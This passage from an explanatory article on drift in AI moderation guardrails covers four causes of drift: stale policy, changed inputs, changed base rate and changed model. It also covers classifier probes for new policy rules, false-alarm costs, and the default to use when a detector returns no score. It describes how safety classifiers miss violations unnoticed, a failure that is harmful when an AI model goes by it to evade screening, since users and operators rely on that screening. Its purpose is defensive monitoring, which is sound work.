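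In five test sequences, one new category followed another, and after each repair the system treated the new mixture as normal. The last category in two of the sequences set off no alarm, so there was no audit and nobody could confirm that the change was harmless. An operator should therefore audit at regular intervals as well as after alarms.

The same probes can help when the policy gains a rule. Sandoval and Topcu added a rule that counts an assistant's promise to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. The detection rates of Llama Guard and another classifier, Beaver, were about 12 percentage points lower for these violations than for the kinds they had been trained on. Probes trained on labels that included the new rule reduced the difference to within two points for both classifiers on one dataset, but a gap remained on the other. This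 approach requires access to the classifier's internal states, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Matching the repair to the cause

The table summarizes the four main causes. Two can occur at once, for example if a company updates its model the same week it opens a new branch.

| Cause | What may look normal | Signal that reveals it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale policy | Inputs, scores, share of messages blocked | The logged version differs from the version in force, or the guardrail fails on freshly labelled cases | Load the current version, then update labels and thresholds; retrain a classifier that has the old policy in its weights |
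| Changed inputs | Scores on replayed test prompts | Live messages or scores differ from the reference, and an audit finds more errors on the new kind of message | A separate threshold if only one error rate has risen; new training data or another detector if both have |
| Changed base rate (the share of violations) | Scores on replayed prompts, true-positive and false-positive rates | The share blocked changes, but audits of allowed and blocked messages find the same error rates | Keep the detector; recalibrate its scores, and reconsider the threshold and the number of reviewers |
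| Changed model | Live messages | Scores on replayed prompts change, or the service reports a different model version | Return to the old model if possible; otherwise reset the threshold, and realign or retrain a probe that ranks messages worse |

The signals in the second and third rows can look identical until people label some messages. If forbidden questions rise from 2% to 10% of traffic, a KS test may raise an alarm even though the detector is as accurate as before. Retraining the detector would waste effort and might introduce new errors.

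### False alarms, and what to do during an investigation

*Request-and-Reverify* (2018) identified false alarms as the main drawback of label-free monitoring, because noise is hard to distinguish from a real change. At high volumes, even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work. In Leong's study, Text-Moderation had a 2% false-alarm rate per stream of 500 prompts. A system with a million requests a day handles 2,000 such streams, so it would raise 40 false alarms a day if the streams were independent. With 300 labels for each alarm and one minute per label, reviewers would spend 200 hours a day on them, and staff would soon start to ignore the alarms.

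The operator could instead run one test a day on a large random sample. If each test has a 2% chance of a false alarm, a false alarm would occur about every 50 days. Using a larger sample can also reveal smaller changes, but the operator may not learn of a sudden fault for several hours.

Leong recommends using alarms to decide what to investigate, not to change enforcement automatically. During the investigation, the operator still has to decide whether to block or allow the affected messages.

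Suppose the pharmacy receives 2,000 emails a day, ten of them violations, and an alarm suggests that the detector now misses five of the ten. The detector also blocks 20 permitted emails a day. Blocking every email would stop five more violations but also block 1,970 more permitted emails. That is worthwhile only if missing a violation is at least 394 times as bad as blocking a permitted email. If there is a one-in-four chance that the fault is real, and a detector that is working normally misses one violation a day, the expected number of misses is two a day and the ratio rises to 985.

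The pharmacy in the previous section considered a miss 20 times as bad, so it should keep answering emails. A company whose guardrail screens for help with weapons might reasonably choose to block them. Both have better options than answering or blocking everything, such as sending only the affected messages to a person or a stronger detector. They can also restore the previous version if the fault began with a new release and the previous version's policy is still in force.

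The operator has to choose a default in advance for when a detector returns no score, because there is no time to weigh the consequences when it happens. Leong used three reasoning models as detectors and limited each reply to 16 tokens. The models used all 16 tokens for reasoning and returned no score for any of 100 prompts. With 500 tokens, two of them scored every prompt and the third scored 99. Leong's software had recorded empty replies as the highest risk, which produced false positives. A system that recorded them as safe would have allowed every violation, and its dashboard would have looked as if there had been no violations to block.
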